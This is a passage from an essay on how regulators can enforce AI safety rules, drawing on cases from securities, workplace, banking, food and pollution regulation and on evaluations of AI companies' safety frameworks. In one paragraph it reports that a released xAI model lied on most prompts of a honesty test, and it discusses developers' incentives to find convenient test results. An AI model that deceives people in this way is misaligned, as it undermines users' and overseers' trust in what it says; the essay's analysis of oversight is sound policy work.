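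Winter and May found that Danish farmers responded better to formal inspection than to coercion, which suggests how a regulator could be both strong and fair. Formality and coercion are separate parts of an inspector's style, so an inspector can state exactly what the law requires, in writing and with a date, without being hostile. An AI regulator would lose this advantage if it mistook vagueness for cooperation.

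Evidence from American workplaces also favours combining leniency with occasional severity. Scholz's *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct* (1997) reports that OSHA jurisdictions reduced injuries more efficiently when they punished less often but more heavily. John Braithwaite's web page *Responsive regulation* lists further studies in support, including a 2016 review by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues of research on corporate crime. The review found that combinations of measures deterred companies more reliably than any single measure. This supports using several tools but doesn't establish that advice should come first.

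### Wall Street, Maine and the City of London

The SEC opened in 1934 facing an industry that had fought its creation. Joseph Kennedy, its first chair, and James Landis, a law professor who had helped draft the securities laws and succeeded Kennedy in 1935, decided that the agency couldn't police Wall Street alone. They left stock exchanges to discipline their own members, under rules that the commission could change, and asked them to adopt new trading rules voluntarily. They also relied on independent accountants to check companies' figures, which gave accountants a lot of work and a reason to support the law. Companies had issued few new securities since the first of the new laws passed in 1933, but they began issuing more in 1935.

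Other parts of the industry needed more pressure. Most large electricity holding companies refused to register under a 1935 law, so the commission sued one of them, Electric Bond and Share, and won in the Supreme Court in 1938. The New York Stock Exchange resisted changes to its management until the commission's third chair, William O. Douglas, threatened to take over its work. Douglas compared the commission's powers to a shotgun kept behind the door. Then in March 1938 the exchange's former president, Richard Whitney, was exposed as a thief, and within months the exchange had a new constitution and a full-time, salaried president.

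Nobody can know whether a harsher start would have worked better. Landis also had an established accounting profession that knew how to check a company's books, and AI regulators have no equivalent.

OSHA's office in Maine, by contrast, had been one of the agency's toughest, yet the state's injury record was among the worst in the country. In 1993, under a scheme known as Maine 200, the office wrote to the 200 employers with the most compensation claims. They could either find and fix hazards themselves and set up a safety programme, in return for fewer inspections and lower fines, or expect a full inspection. All but two chose the first option.

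By OSHA's account, the employers found about 14 times as many hazards in two years as its inspectors could have cited, and nearly six in ten reduced their injury rates. But OSHA had no comparison group. It had chosen firms with unusually many claims, and some of those firms would have improved anyway. Maine had also recently tightened its compensation rules. Maine 200 made its threat in the same letter as its offer of help, whereas the pyramid starts with advice and escalates only when that fails.

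In 1997 OSHA tried to extend the idea nationwide by inviting about 12,000 dangerous workplaces to join a Cooperative Compliance Program. Employers that adopted a comprehensive safety programme would reduce their chance of inspection by 70 to 90 percent, and the rest could expect an inspection. The US Chamber of Commerce sued, and in April 1999 a federal appeals court struck the programme down because it required more than existing law did and OSHA hadn't consulted the public first. The court called its voluntary form "but a veil for the threat it obscures". An AI regulator that promises to leave developers alone if they run a particular test could face the same argument, at least in the United States, so it may be safer to consult the public on the test before making that promise.

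Britain tried cooperation with very little threat of punishment. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised British banks from 1998 to 2013, said it was not an enforcement-led regulator. Politicians wanted it gentler still. In 2005 Gordon Brown, then finance minister, promised business "not just a light touch but a limited touch".

In September 2007 customers queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that depended heavily on short-term borrowing. Less than three months earlier, the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) had approved a change that let the bank hold less capital. The FSA's internal auditors later found that its supervisors had given Northern Rock no programme for reducing its risks and had allowed three years between full reviews, the longest gap available. In 2009 the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, concluded that a "principles-based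 approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". A wider review that year by the FSA's chair, Adair Turner, found that supervisors had concentrated on whether banks had suitable procedures and had left the banks' boards to judge whether the business was safe.

Ayres and Braithwaite could fairly reply that this enforcement pyramid had no credible threat of severe punishment at the top. But a willingness to punish wouldn't have been enough, because much of what the banks did was legal and the supervisors didn't recognise how dangerous it was. A regulator can't begin tit for tat until it notices that something is wrong. One on friendly terms with an AI developer that has all the right committees could miss a danger in the same way.

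### Delay, favouritism and capture

Even a regulator that is willing to escalate may do it too slowly. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin, who showed that a firm that expects to negotiate can gain by holding out even when complying would be cheaper than the penalty, because it postpones the cost and may win concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that each refusal should bring a higher penalty and more frequent inspections, which removes the gain from holding out.

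Starting with advice works if the steps are quick. Suppose an AI regulator allows three months for advice, three for a warning and three more for the developer to answer a proposed fine. A developer that releases a model every six months will have replaced the model in dispute before it pays anything. If the regulator then starts again with advice for the new model, the developer never gets past a warning. The EPA avoids this problem because a plant's high-priority status carries over to its next violation. An AI regulator could likewise attach the warning to the developer, so that a skipped test on the next model leads straight to a fine.

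For the gravest dangers, any delay may be too long. In *Really responsive regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) accept much of the pyramid but object to climbing it mechanically, arguing that the regulator may have to start near the top where a violation could be catastrophic. If a developer were about to release a model that had failed the developer's own bioweapons test, few people would want officials to start with advice.

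Under escalation, two firms can also commit the same violation and be treated differently because one apologised and the other argued. Ayres and Braithwaite think this is defensible if the regulator is patient, gives plenty of warning and treats each firm according to how it responds. But a firm's response is hard to measure. A large developer can afford a government-relations team that answers every letter politely, while a small one may seem evasive because its only lawyer is busy. Officials could reduce this unfairness by escalating after events they can date, such as a missed deadline, and ignoring how polite the firm was.

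Long, friendly relationships also risk capture, where officials come to serve the industry they supervise. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage capture. Their remedy is "tripartism", in which the regulator shares its information with a public-interest group and gives it a seat in the negotiations and the same power to take a firm to court. In a workplace, the group might be a trade union. The choice of group is less obvious for AI, because most of the people a dangerous model could harm belong to no organisation, and the evidence may include trade secrets or instructions for causing harm. Braithwaite later proposed a version for weak regulators, who escalate by bringing in more outside organisations to put pressure on the firm.

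The last step can also be so drastic that nobody expects the regulator to take it. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a broadcasting regulator whose only real power is to close a television station. That threat is credible only for an extraordinary offence, so stations can safely ignore it for anything less. Taking a leading AI model off the market would disrupt every business that depends on it, and its developer knows this. The solution is to have several steps in between. If its legal powers allow, a regulator could restrict one capability, require an outside evaluation at the developer's expense, or delay the next release. California has the opposite problem, because its penalty is credible but too small.

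Severe powers may still be useful if a regulator rarely exercises them. Braithwaite and colleagues classified 96 Australian regulators and found a group that had enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or stopping production on an oil rig, but hardly ever used them or even prosecuted anyone. Braithwaite called them "benign big guns" and suggested that their power allowed them to rely on persuasion. He also acknowledged that the data couldn't show whether they achieved their goals. A regulator might never use its powers because the industry complies, or because the regulator has stopped looking for violations.

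Baldwin and Black argue that the pyramid works less well when a firm breaks a rule for reasons unrelated to the regulator's last move, such as a shortage of skills or managers who can't control their staff. If officials treat every failure as defiance, they will escalate as quickly against a developer that can't build a reliable test as against one that refuses to. Baldwin and Black therefore want regulators to consider a firm's capacities as well as its attitude, and to change their methods when the existing ones aren't working. For an AI regulator, that could mean asking why a test is missing before sending a warning. A developer that has advertised for evaluators, set aside computing time and produced two failed attempts probably needs technical help.

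## What makes a company better at complying, and not only better at appearing to comply?

An official who can't judge a safety test can still ask who ran it, how much computing time it used and what the company did with the result. The official can learn a good deal from the answers about how able the company is to comply.

The eighth commitment of the EU's Code of Practice covers two parts of that capacity, responsibilities and resources. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to interpret the commitment and includes a checklist for developers. The Code distinguishes four responsibilities. Risk owners manage a risk from day to day, as a head of research might for the models their team trains. Other staff support and monitor the owners, typically under a chief risk officer. Auditors provide assurance by checking that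 the arrangement works, and the board or one of its committees oversees everything. Dividing the work this way makes it harder for the person who wants to release a model to be the only judge of whether it is safe.

Developers must also give these people money, staff, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to forget, but a thorough test of an advanced model may need the same chips that the product teams want, and a risk officer without chips, however senior, has to wait to run it.

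Each part of compliance capacity has a cheap imitation:

| Part | Evidence that it exists | Cheap imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Named people responsible for risk | Dated decisions and objections with their names on them | An organisation chart |
| Staff and computing power for tests | Hours and computing time used before each release | A budget that other teams can raid |
| Incident detection | Logs that someone reads, and near misses that staff reported | A reporting address that nobody uses |
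| Records | Raw results from the time, including failed runs | A summary written for the regulator |
| Authority to delay a release | A launch that someone delayed | A sentence in the safety framework |

The last row is the hardest to check, because a careful developer may never have needed to delay anything. Officials could then ask who would have decided whether to delay the latest model, and which result would have led to a delay. If managers name different people, nobody has the authority to make that decision.

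It also matters whom officials talk to. Garry Gray and Susan Silbey observed safety practices at several sites and found that employees saw the regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle, depending on their expertise and authority and how regularly they dealt with it. An AI regulator that meets only a developer's lawyers will probably learn little about how the developer's evaluators work, and those evaluators will have no reason to see the regulator as an ally.

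### How cosmetic compliance arises

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to US civil-rights law, which banned discrimination at work but didn't spell out what an employer had to do to comply. Employers adopted things they could show to a court, such as written policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices, and personnel specialists spread these from firm to firm. In a 2011 analysis of 1,024 federal rulings on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999, Edelman and colleagues found that judges increasingly accepted these as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked, particularly when a case depended on something judges couldn't observe.

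Companies can end up only appearing to comply without anyone being dishonest. When a rule is vague, firms copy each other's interpretation of it, and officials who lack a better reference adopt that interpretation as the standard. This could easily happen with AI safety rules. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* found precedents for most of the Code's safety measures in the documents of at least five companies. Encouragingly, this suggests the measures are feasible, but it also means that companies' existing paperwork already resembles what is expected under the Code.

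Some firms deliberately appear to comply while breaking the law. Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* explains why American law encourages this. In many fields, a company faces a smaller penalty, or none, if it can show that it had an "effective" compliance programme. The signs of such a programme are easy to copy, and courts and regulators struggle to tell whether it worked. A firm that profits from breaking the law can therefore set up a programme that looks effective and keep breaking the law. Honest firms also end up paying for elaborate programmes, because any large organisation will eventually have a violation and needs a programme at least as elaborate as its competitors' in case it has to defend itself.

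Krawiec found little evidence in 2003 that internal compliance programmes reduced misconduct. Later evidence suggests that some parts of a programme work much better than others. In 2006 Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared the measures that 708 American workplaces had used over three decades to bring more women and Black people into management. Diversity training and evaluations of managers achieved the least. Making particular people responsible, through dedicated staff, a committee or a formal plan, achieved the most, and training worked better in workplaces that had done so. Diversifying management is very different from testing AI models, but the result supports the Code's emphasis on named responsibility.

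Even a compliance programme that works can go out of date. Yockey (2012) argues that American enforcement against foreign bribery encourages companies to build static programmes, which can't deal with a risk that keeps changing. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it approved a list of tests and then rewarded developers for running those same tests for the next five years.

### What developers promise and what they do

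California has no routine procedure for checking whether developers follow their safety frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. For now, most public evidence about compliance comes from researchers and campaigners.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. These scores measure only what the companies had promised in writing, so a company could score badly despite testing its models well, or score well despite testing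 them badly.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since the older industries have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would score 75 percent and the median was 20. Most of the companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while measuring AI risks may require methods that don't exist yet. If so, a regulator with few technical experts could start by insisting on proper governance.

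The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) drew on a wider range of evidence. The institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, gathered public documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026. It also sent nine companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in up to six areas, using 37 indicators that each expert weighted as they saw fit. The overall score is an average on a scale where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

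| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The institute acknowledges that it couldn't verify what companies said about themselves, and that a low grade may reflect secrecy as well as poor practice. Mistral, for instance, had published no safety framework, but the Code requires signatories to give theirs to the AI Office, so the office may have documents the graders never saw.

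The comments are more useful to a regulator than the grades, especially the comments about who can stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind it was unclear which body could halt a release independently of the executives, and xAI had no defined decision-maker. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said the testing did not finish until after a period of broad internal use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous.

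A third assessment is more flattering. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used 30 indicators and public information up to the end of 2024 to check whether 16 companies had kept their 2023 promises to the US government. OpenAI scored 83 percent and Apple 13 percent. The promises were often vague, which made them easier to satisfy than a standard borrowed from nuclear power, so OpenAI's 83 percent can't be compared with Anthropic's 34 percent.

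Individual cases show more clearly how a company's releases can differ from its promises. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for the Midas Project, describes several. The Midas Project is a watchdog group that also accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 percent of the time, and said the limit didn't apply to coding models. A later model lied 49 percent of the time, just under the limit.

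Google had promised to run new evaluations whenever an update materially improved a model's performance. In February 2026 it released a version of Gemini's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that the earlier model's evaluations still applied, then said additional evaluations had confirmed the update was safe. Google may well have run them. A dated record of the tests would settle the question in minutes, but Google would not have to produce one unless an official had the power to demand it.

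Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to meet the law's requirements, while its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Gallagher calls the legal document much thinner and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its levels of risk. Anthropic says the document describes how the company assesses and reduces threats including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and praises the law for leaving developers flexibility in how they meet it. SB 53 lets a company decide how much to promise, so both descriptions can be true.

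In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped the voluntary policy's promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think the company had given in to it. Still, any rule that attaches a burdensome duty to a test result gives the developer a reason to want a particular result. That is a good reason to keep the people who run the test separate from those responsible for the launch date.

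### Telling firms what the rule requires

The cheapest way to make a company better at complying is to explain the rule. A paper from the OECD (1993), an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists "failure of understanding" first among the reasons for non-compliance.

The British researchers Robyn Fairman and Charlotte Yapp studied small food businesses, which had to identify the hazards in their own kitchens and decide how to control them. Many owners hadn't done this but believed they were complying because they had done what the inspector asked for on the last visit. They waited for the next visit instead of looking for hazards themselves, so they missed whatever the inspector had missed. Fairman and Yapp concluded in 2005 that self-regulation suits small businesses badly and that specific instructions work better.

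A start-up that comes under the European rules needs a short list of what to write down, and perhaps an example. METR (2025), which evaluates advanced models, has released a free template for the safety framework that the Code requires for the riskiest models. It includes headings for qualified evaluation teams and adequate resources. An honest developer can use the template to see what is missing, but a dishonest one can quickly fill it in without doing the work it describes.

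Cooperative escalation starts with explaining the rule, and a sweep can also do this cheaply if officials state in the questionnaire what a good answer contains. Officials would undo the benefit if they treated requests for advice as confessions, because firms would stop asking. They would also do harm if their instructions were so detailed that a large developer, like Fairman and Yapp's restaurant owners, looked only for the hazards on the official list. So a start-up should get instructions, and a leading laboratory should also have to explain which dangers it has found that the regulator didn't mention.

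### Which firms keep a promise to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants that were subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had publicly committed to finding and correcting their own violations, and Short and Toffel examined which of these plants then improved.

Plants were more likely to keep their promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were significantly less likely to keep it.

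Close surveillance and few threats can work together because they do different things. A manager who promises to look for problems because an inspection is imminent has a reason to do just enough to pass it. One who volunteers probably cares more about the result, and regular visits keep the work from slipping when money is short. Short told Ruvinsky that activists can also help monitor companies.

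The study can't fully separate the effect of a threat from existing differences between threatened plants and others, since regulators tend to threaten plants they already distrust. It also doesn't establish why poor performers failed. Some may have been unwilling and others unable. Signing a form is unlikely to make a plant good at auditing its emissions if it can't control them.

The finding about threats raises a concern about schemes like Maine 200, where employers promised a safety programme to avoid a full inspection. It suggests that regulators should check promises made under that sort of pressure more closely than others. The same applies to promises from developers that signed the Code of Practice mainly to avoid extra information requests.

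Self-policing fits cooperative escalation if the regulator inspects the whole industry regularly enough for firms to know that it is checking their competitors too. It fails if officials stop checking firms once they have signed up. A developer that has already broken several promises needs specific orders and deadlines instead.

### Rewarding firms that report themselves

Firms can usually find their own violations more cheaply than a regulator can (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002, *Big Field, Small Potatoes*), but fear of punishment often stops them from looking. The EPA introduced its Audit Policy in 1995 to remove that fear. If a firm discovers a violation through a systematic audit, reports it promptly (within 21 days, under the current version) and corrects it, the agency drops the punitive part of the fine. A firm that meets the other conditions but found the violation by chance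 gets a 75 percent reduction. The agency can still recover any money the firm saved by breaking the rule, and the policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm.

How well the discount works depends on the chance that the regulator would have discovered the violation anyway. Suppose the punitive fine is $100,000. With a 75 percent reduction, reporting costs the firm $25,000 for certain, while staying silent costs it, on average, $100,000 times the chance of discovery. A firm that considers only these costs will stay silent if that chance is below 25 percent. Even a complete waiver may not be enough when the repair is expensive, because a firm that stays silent may avoid paying for that too.

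Pfaff and colleagues compared the violations that firms reported under the policy with those the EPA found itself. The self-reported violations were typically minor, and more often about paperwork than pollution. The calculation predicts this, because a firm can fix a minor violation cheaply and admit it safely.

Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, reported better results for firms that used the policy. On average, plants that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less. But they found strong evidence of these effects only among plants with clean records, and none among plants with worse records, so a self-report from a plant with a worse record was of little use in predicting its later behavior.

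The rules are too new for AI developers to have a compliance history, so a regulator can't use past records to decide whose reports to trust. A first sweep of inspections would start to create those records. Until then, it would be risky to inspect a developer less just because it had reported something.

For AI, the most valuable reports would be about incidents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) credits incident reporting with major safety improvements in aviation, health care and nuclear power. American aviation shows that it matters who reads the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots distrusted it. NASA took over the next year and removed names from the reports. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can generally avoid a penalty, unless it involved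 an accident or a crime.

California also has one office that reviews incident reports and another that sues, but SB 53 doesn't promise developers leniency for reporting. Suppose an incident report would reveal a violation with a maximum penalty of $1 million, and hiding the incident would be a second violation with the same maximum. If the attorney general always sued and won the maximum, reporting would cost the developer $1 million, and the expected cost of hiding the incident would be $2 million multiplied by the chance of discovery. Hiding it would be cheaper if that chance was below half. Many incidents involve no violation, and a scandal could cost far more than either penalty, but a lawyer advising the developer would still hesitate to recommend reporting.

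Self-reporting suits both a sweep and cooperative escalation. In a sweep, the regulator can offer every developer the same period in which to come forward, much as the SEC did with investment advisers. Under escalation, a prompt report can keep a developer on a lower step. But if the regulator used a developer's own incident report to prosecute it as an example, other developers would learn to disclose less. Complete immunity would also be wrong, since a reckless company could then protect itself by confessing. A sensible compromise is to reduce the penalty for what a developer reports promptly and raise it for what the developer hid, while leaving officials free to act on evidence they find independently.

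### Monitors and deferred prosecution

Prosecutors sometimes use a case to change how a company operates internally. In a deferred prosecution agreement, they file charges but promise to drop them after a few years if the company pays a penalty, cooperates and reforms. A non-prosecution agreement is similar, but prosecutors file no charges. Either agreement may require an independent monitor, usually a lawyer or consultant whom the company pays and the prosecutors approve. The monitor examines the compliance programme, recommends changes and reports on whether the company has made them.

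This is the tool that best fits exemplary prosecution, because the punishment results in new staff, systems and lines of authority at the company. SB 53 is a civil law, but a settlement with the attorney general could include similar terms.

The American law professor Brandon Garrett collected these agreements and found the results hard to judge. Of 255 that federal prosecutors reached with companies from 2001 to 2012, only about a quarter required a monitor. Many told the company to adopt a compliance programme without requiring anyone to test whether it worked. Some large companies got into trouble again. In a later analysis running to 2014, Garrett found that prosecutors had charged individuals in only about a third of the cases, so the managers involved often kept clean records.

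Monitors' reports usually stay secret too. In 2016 a judge ordered the release of one about the bank HSBC, which had admitted serious failures in its controls against money laundering, but an appeals court reversed the order the next year. Secrecy encourages employees to speak openly to the monitor, but it also prevents competitors and researchers from learning which fixes lasted.

In January 2021 Boeing settled a charge that it had deceived the aviation regulator about the 737 MAX, after two crashes that killed 346 people. The agreement required it to improve its compliance programme over three years but didn't require an independent monitor. In January 2024, two days before the term ended, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. In May 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design and enforce an adequate programme, but it dropped the case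 in 2025 in return for another agreement. An independent monitor would have checked the programme during those three years, though that might not have prevented the accident.

An AI settlement could avoid some of these problems by specifying the capacity the developer must build. It could require a working incident log within six months, a fixed share of computing time for safety tests, and a risk officer who can delay a launch and whom only the board can overrule. It could also require the monitor to publish its reports with trade secrets removed. These requirements would be wasted if the monitor only counted policies and training sessions and couldn't tell a serious evaluation from a superficial one.

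## How can a regulator enforce rules it lacks the expertise to check?

Officials can prove some violations of AI safety rules without knowing anything about AI. A missing document is the easiest to prove, because officials only need to check whether a large Californian developer has a safety framework on its website.

Proving that a company broke a promise takes more work. If a framework says the company will test every new model for help with cyberattacks before release, an investigator has to obtain the test records and compare their dates with the launch. That takes legal power and some idea of where companies keep such records, but the investigator doesn't have to judge whether the test was any good. Precise promises are easier to enforce. xAI set a numerical limit on how often a model could lie, whereas Google promised new evaluations after a "material" improvement, and an official needs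 some knowledge of AI to argue about what is material.

A poor safety judgement is the hardest violation to prove. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help someone make a dangerous virus, gets useless answers, and concludes that the model is safe. The model may lack the knowledge. Or the testers may have allowed it only one attempt, given it no search tool, and left in place the training that makes it refuse such questions, which a thief who stole the model could remove. To show that the test was inadequate, an official has to know that a better one existed and, ideally, run it.

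California's law barely covers such cases, since a developer that honestly follows a weak framework has probably complied. The AI Act covers them because it requires state-of-the-art evaluations. The European Commission therefore has both a harder job and stronger powers than California's attorney general.

### What each strategy can prove

| Strategy | Missing document | Broken promise | Poor safety judgement | What officials learn |
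|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplary prosecution | Easy to prove, but rarely worth a lawsuit | Strong | Weak | A lot about one company |
| Sweep | Strong | Good, if officials ask for original records | Limited to comparing companies | What most companies do |
| Cooperative escalation | Good, since a reminder is often enough | Fair, if companies admit mistakes | Weak at proving it, better at correcting it | How developers choose and run their tests |

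Lawsuits work well when a company has broken a promise, because a court can order it to hand over internal messages and make its managers testify under oath. They work badly when the company has shown poor judgement, because a rich developer can hire several experts for every one the state can find, and a judge who knows less than any of them has to choose between them. Officials will understand that one company very well by the end of the case, but their knowledge may cover only the models it sold three years earlier.

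Of the three strategies, cooperative escalation best helps officials learn the technical subject. Over several meetings, a developer's engineers can explain why they chose one test over another, and officials can ask basic questions they would avoid in court. But officials who learn the subject only from the companies they supervise may adopt those companies' assumptions. A sweep partly corrects for this by showing them how differently other developers approach the same problem.

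### Rules that require a plan

Other regulators have already had to supervise work they can't easily judge. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three ways of writing a rule. The government can require particular equipment or methods, require a result, such as a limit on emissions, or require firms to study their own risks and plan how to control them. The third approach, called management-based regulation, makes most sense when officials can't readily measure the result and when firms differ too much, or change too quickly, for one method to suit them all, and both conditions hold for advanced AI.

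The main example is food safety. American meat inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff", which can't detect bacteria. From 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to identify each hazard in their process, find the points where they could control it, set and monitor a limit at each point, and record what they did when something exceeded the limit. An AI developer's safety framework has much the same structure, with dangerous capabilities in place of bacteria.

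Coglianese and Lazer analyse the firm's decision in two steps. The firm first decides whether to pay for planning, at a cost Cₚ. Only after planning does it learn M, the amount it would gain or lose by acting on the plan. Without any regulation, it plans if the expected value of M exceeds Cₚ, and it acts if M turns out to be positive. What the regulator has to enforce depends on both:

| | Acting on the plan pays | Acting on the plan loses money |
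|---|---|---|
| **Planning looks worthwhile to the firm** | Nothing | Carrying out the plan |
| **Planning looks too expensive to the firm** | Planning | Both |

Massachusetts relied on the bottom-left case. It required firms that used large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to follow their plans. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified while planning, presumably because many of those projects saved money.

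AI safety testing mostly belongs in the bottom-right case, which Coglianese and Lazer think is the most common. A thorough test is expensive, and what it finds may delay a launch. Making firms fix the hazards they find, without also making them look, can make things worse. In one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, a firm thinks there is a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a saving of $1 million, so planning is worth $100,000 to it. If there is also a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a hazard that the regulator will force it to fix for $2 million, the expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the firm prefers not to plan. Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause created a similar incentive not to look for hazards.

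In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a regulator may only need to check how much effort a firm put into its plan if the firm will want to act on whatever it discovers. That check isn't enough when the findings are unwelcome, because a firm can put a lot of effort into a study that avoids the important question. Coglianese and Lazer warn that if regulators can't evaluate the planning, firms will probably produce plans that "minimize the firms' costs rather than maximize net societal benefits".

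The early years of the food rules show this. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates fish, could visit each processor only once a year. On about half of those visits, the production line it had chosen wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule began, most fish processors still had plans that broke it. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant all the time, but they could tell only whether the plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Its two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. They also recorded repeat violations inconsistently, partly because the department had never defined what counted as a repeat. That would be a serious problem for cooperative escalation, which depends on knowing whether a firm has committed the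 same violation before.

A regulator can help make up for limited expertise by approving plans before firms use them, as Canada does for fish processors. This works best when the criteria are vague and there are few sites. The number of leading AI developers is small enough for this approach, but the shortage of people who could understand the plans is an obstacle. A regulator can also keep the binding rule general and put the detail into voluntary guidance, roughly as the EU does with the AI Act and its Code of Practice.

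Officials could also turn some questions of judgement into promises they can check. Before a test begins, they could ask the developer to write down how it will run the test, which result would stop the release, and why. If the model reaches that result and the developer releases it anyway, officials can identify the violation by comparing the written plan with the test results. A developer could choose a threshold that no model will reach, but it would have to justify that choice in writing, and officials could compare it with the thresholds its competitors chose.

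### Why more inspections achieved little in Gujarat

Inspecting more often doesn't necessarily make up for poor information. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, that doubled the inspection rate at one group of industrial plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. The plants inspected more often complied only slightly more than the others.

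The extra inspections were random and mostly went to plants where they did little good. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it believed to be the dirtiest. Half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while the plants it suspected most might receive ten. Random inspections found fewer extreme violators, and the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them, so a plant slightly over the limit probably had little to fear from one more visit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

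So the inspectors had useful knowledge that no formula for random visits could replace. But the study also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution at individual plants, and that better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

The American workplace inspections that reduced injuries by 9 percent were also random, but they covered unusually dangerous workplaces, and inspectors required employers to fix the problems they found. Random selection is a good way to measure what inspections achieve, and it prevents favouritism, but it is wasteful if the regulator takes no action after most visits.

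AI officials don't yet have the kind of knowledge that Gujarat's inspectors had built up, and they won't learn which of a developer's many tests deserves a closer look by doubling the number of questionnaires. An official who has spent a month repeating one developer's cyberattack evaluation may know much better what to ask the next developer.

### When auditors tell the truth

Gujarat also used private experts, but for years their audits produced little more than paperwork. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had needed an annual audit from a certified firm, whose staff visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. The rules looked strict. Each four-person team needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that reported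 falsely could lose its certificate.

But the plants chose and paid their auditors. Both auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Taking the measurements usually cost more than that, so some auditors were presumably inventing the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely read them.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed these arrangements for about half of 473 plants over two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat fee that covered the real cost of the work. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched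 the repeats.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent, to around 6 percent of readings. The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual variation between readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

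Some audit firms worked in both groups of the Gujarat experiment and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so they already knew how to measure pollution. This matters for AI because discussion of outside evaluators tends to focus on their qualifications, and Gujarat's auditors were well qualified even when they reported less honestly.

The experiment changed four things at once, so Duflo and colleagues couldn't say how much each contributed, although other evidence suggested that paying for accuracy helped. Pollution is also much easier to check than AI safety. Two honest engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney, but honest AI evaluators may disagree about how hard to push a model before concluding that it can't do something. Repeating a test would reliably expose a developer or evaluator that never ran it or changed the results, but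 would less reliably expose one that chose the wrong test.

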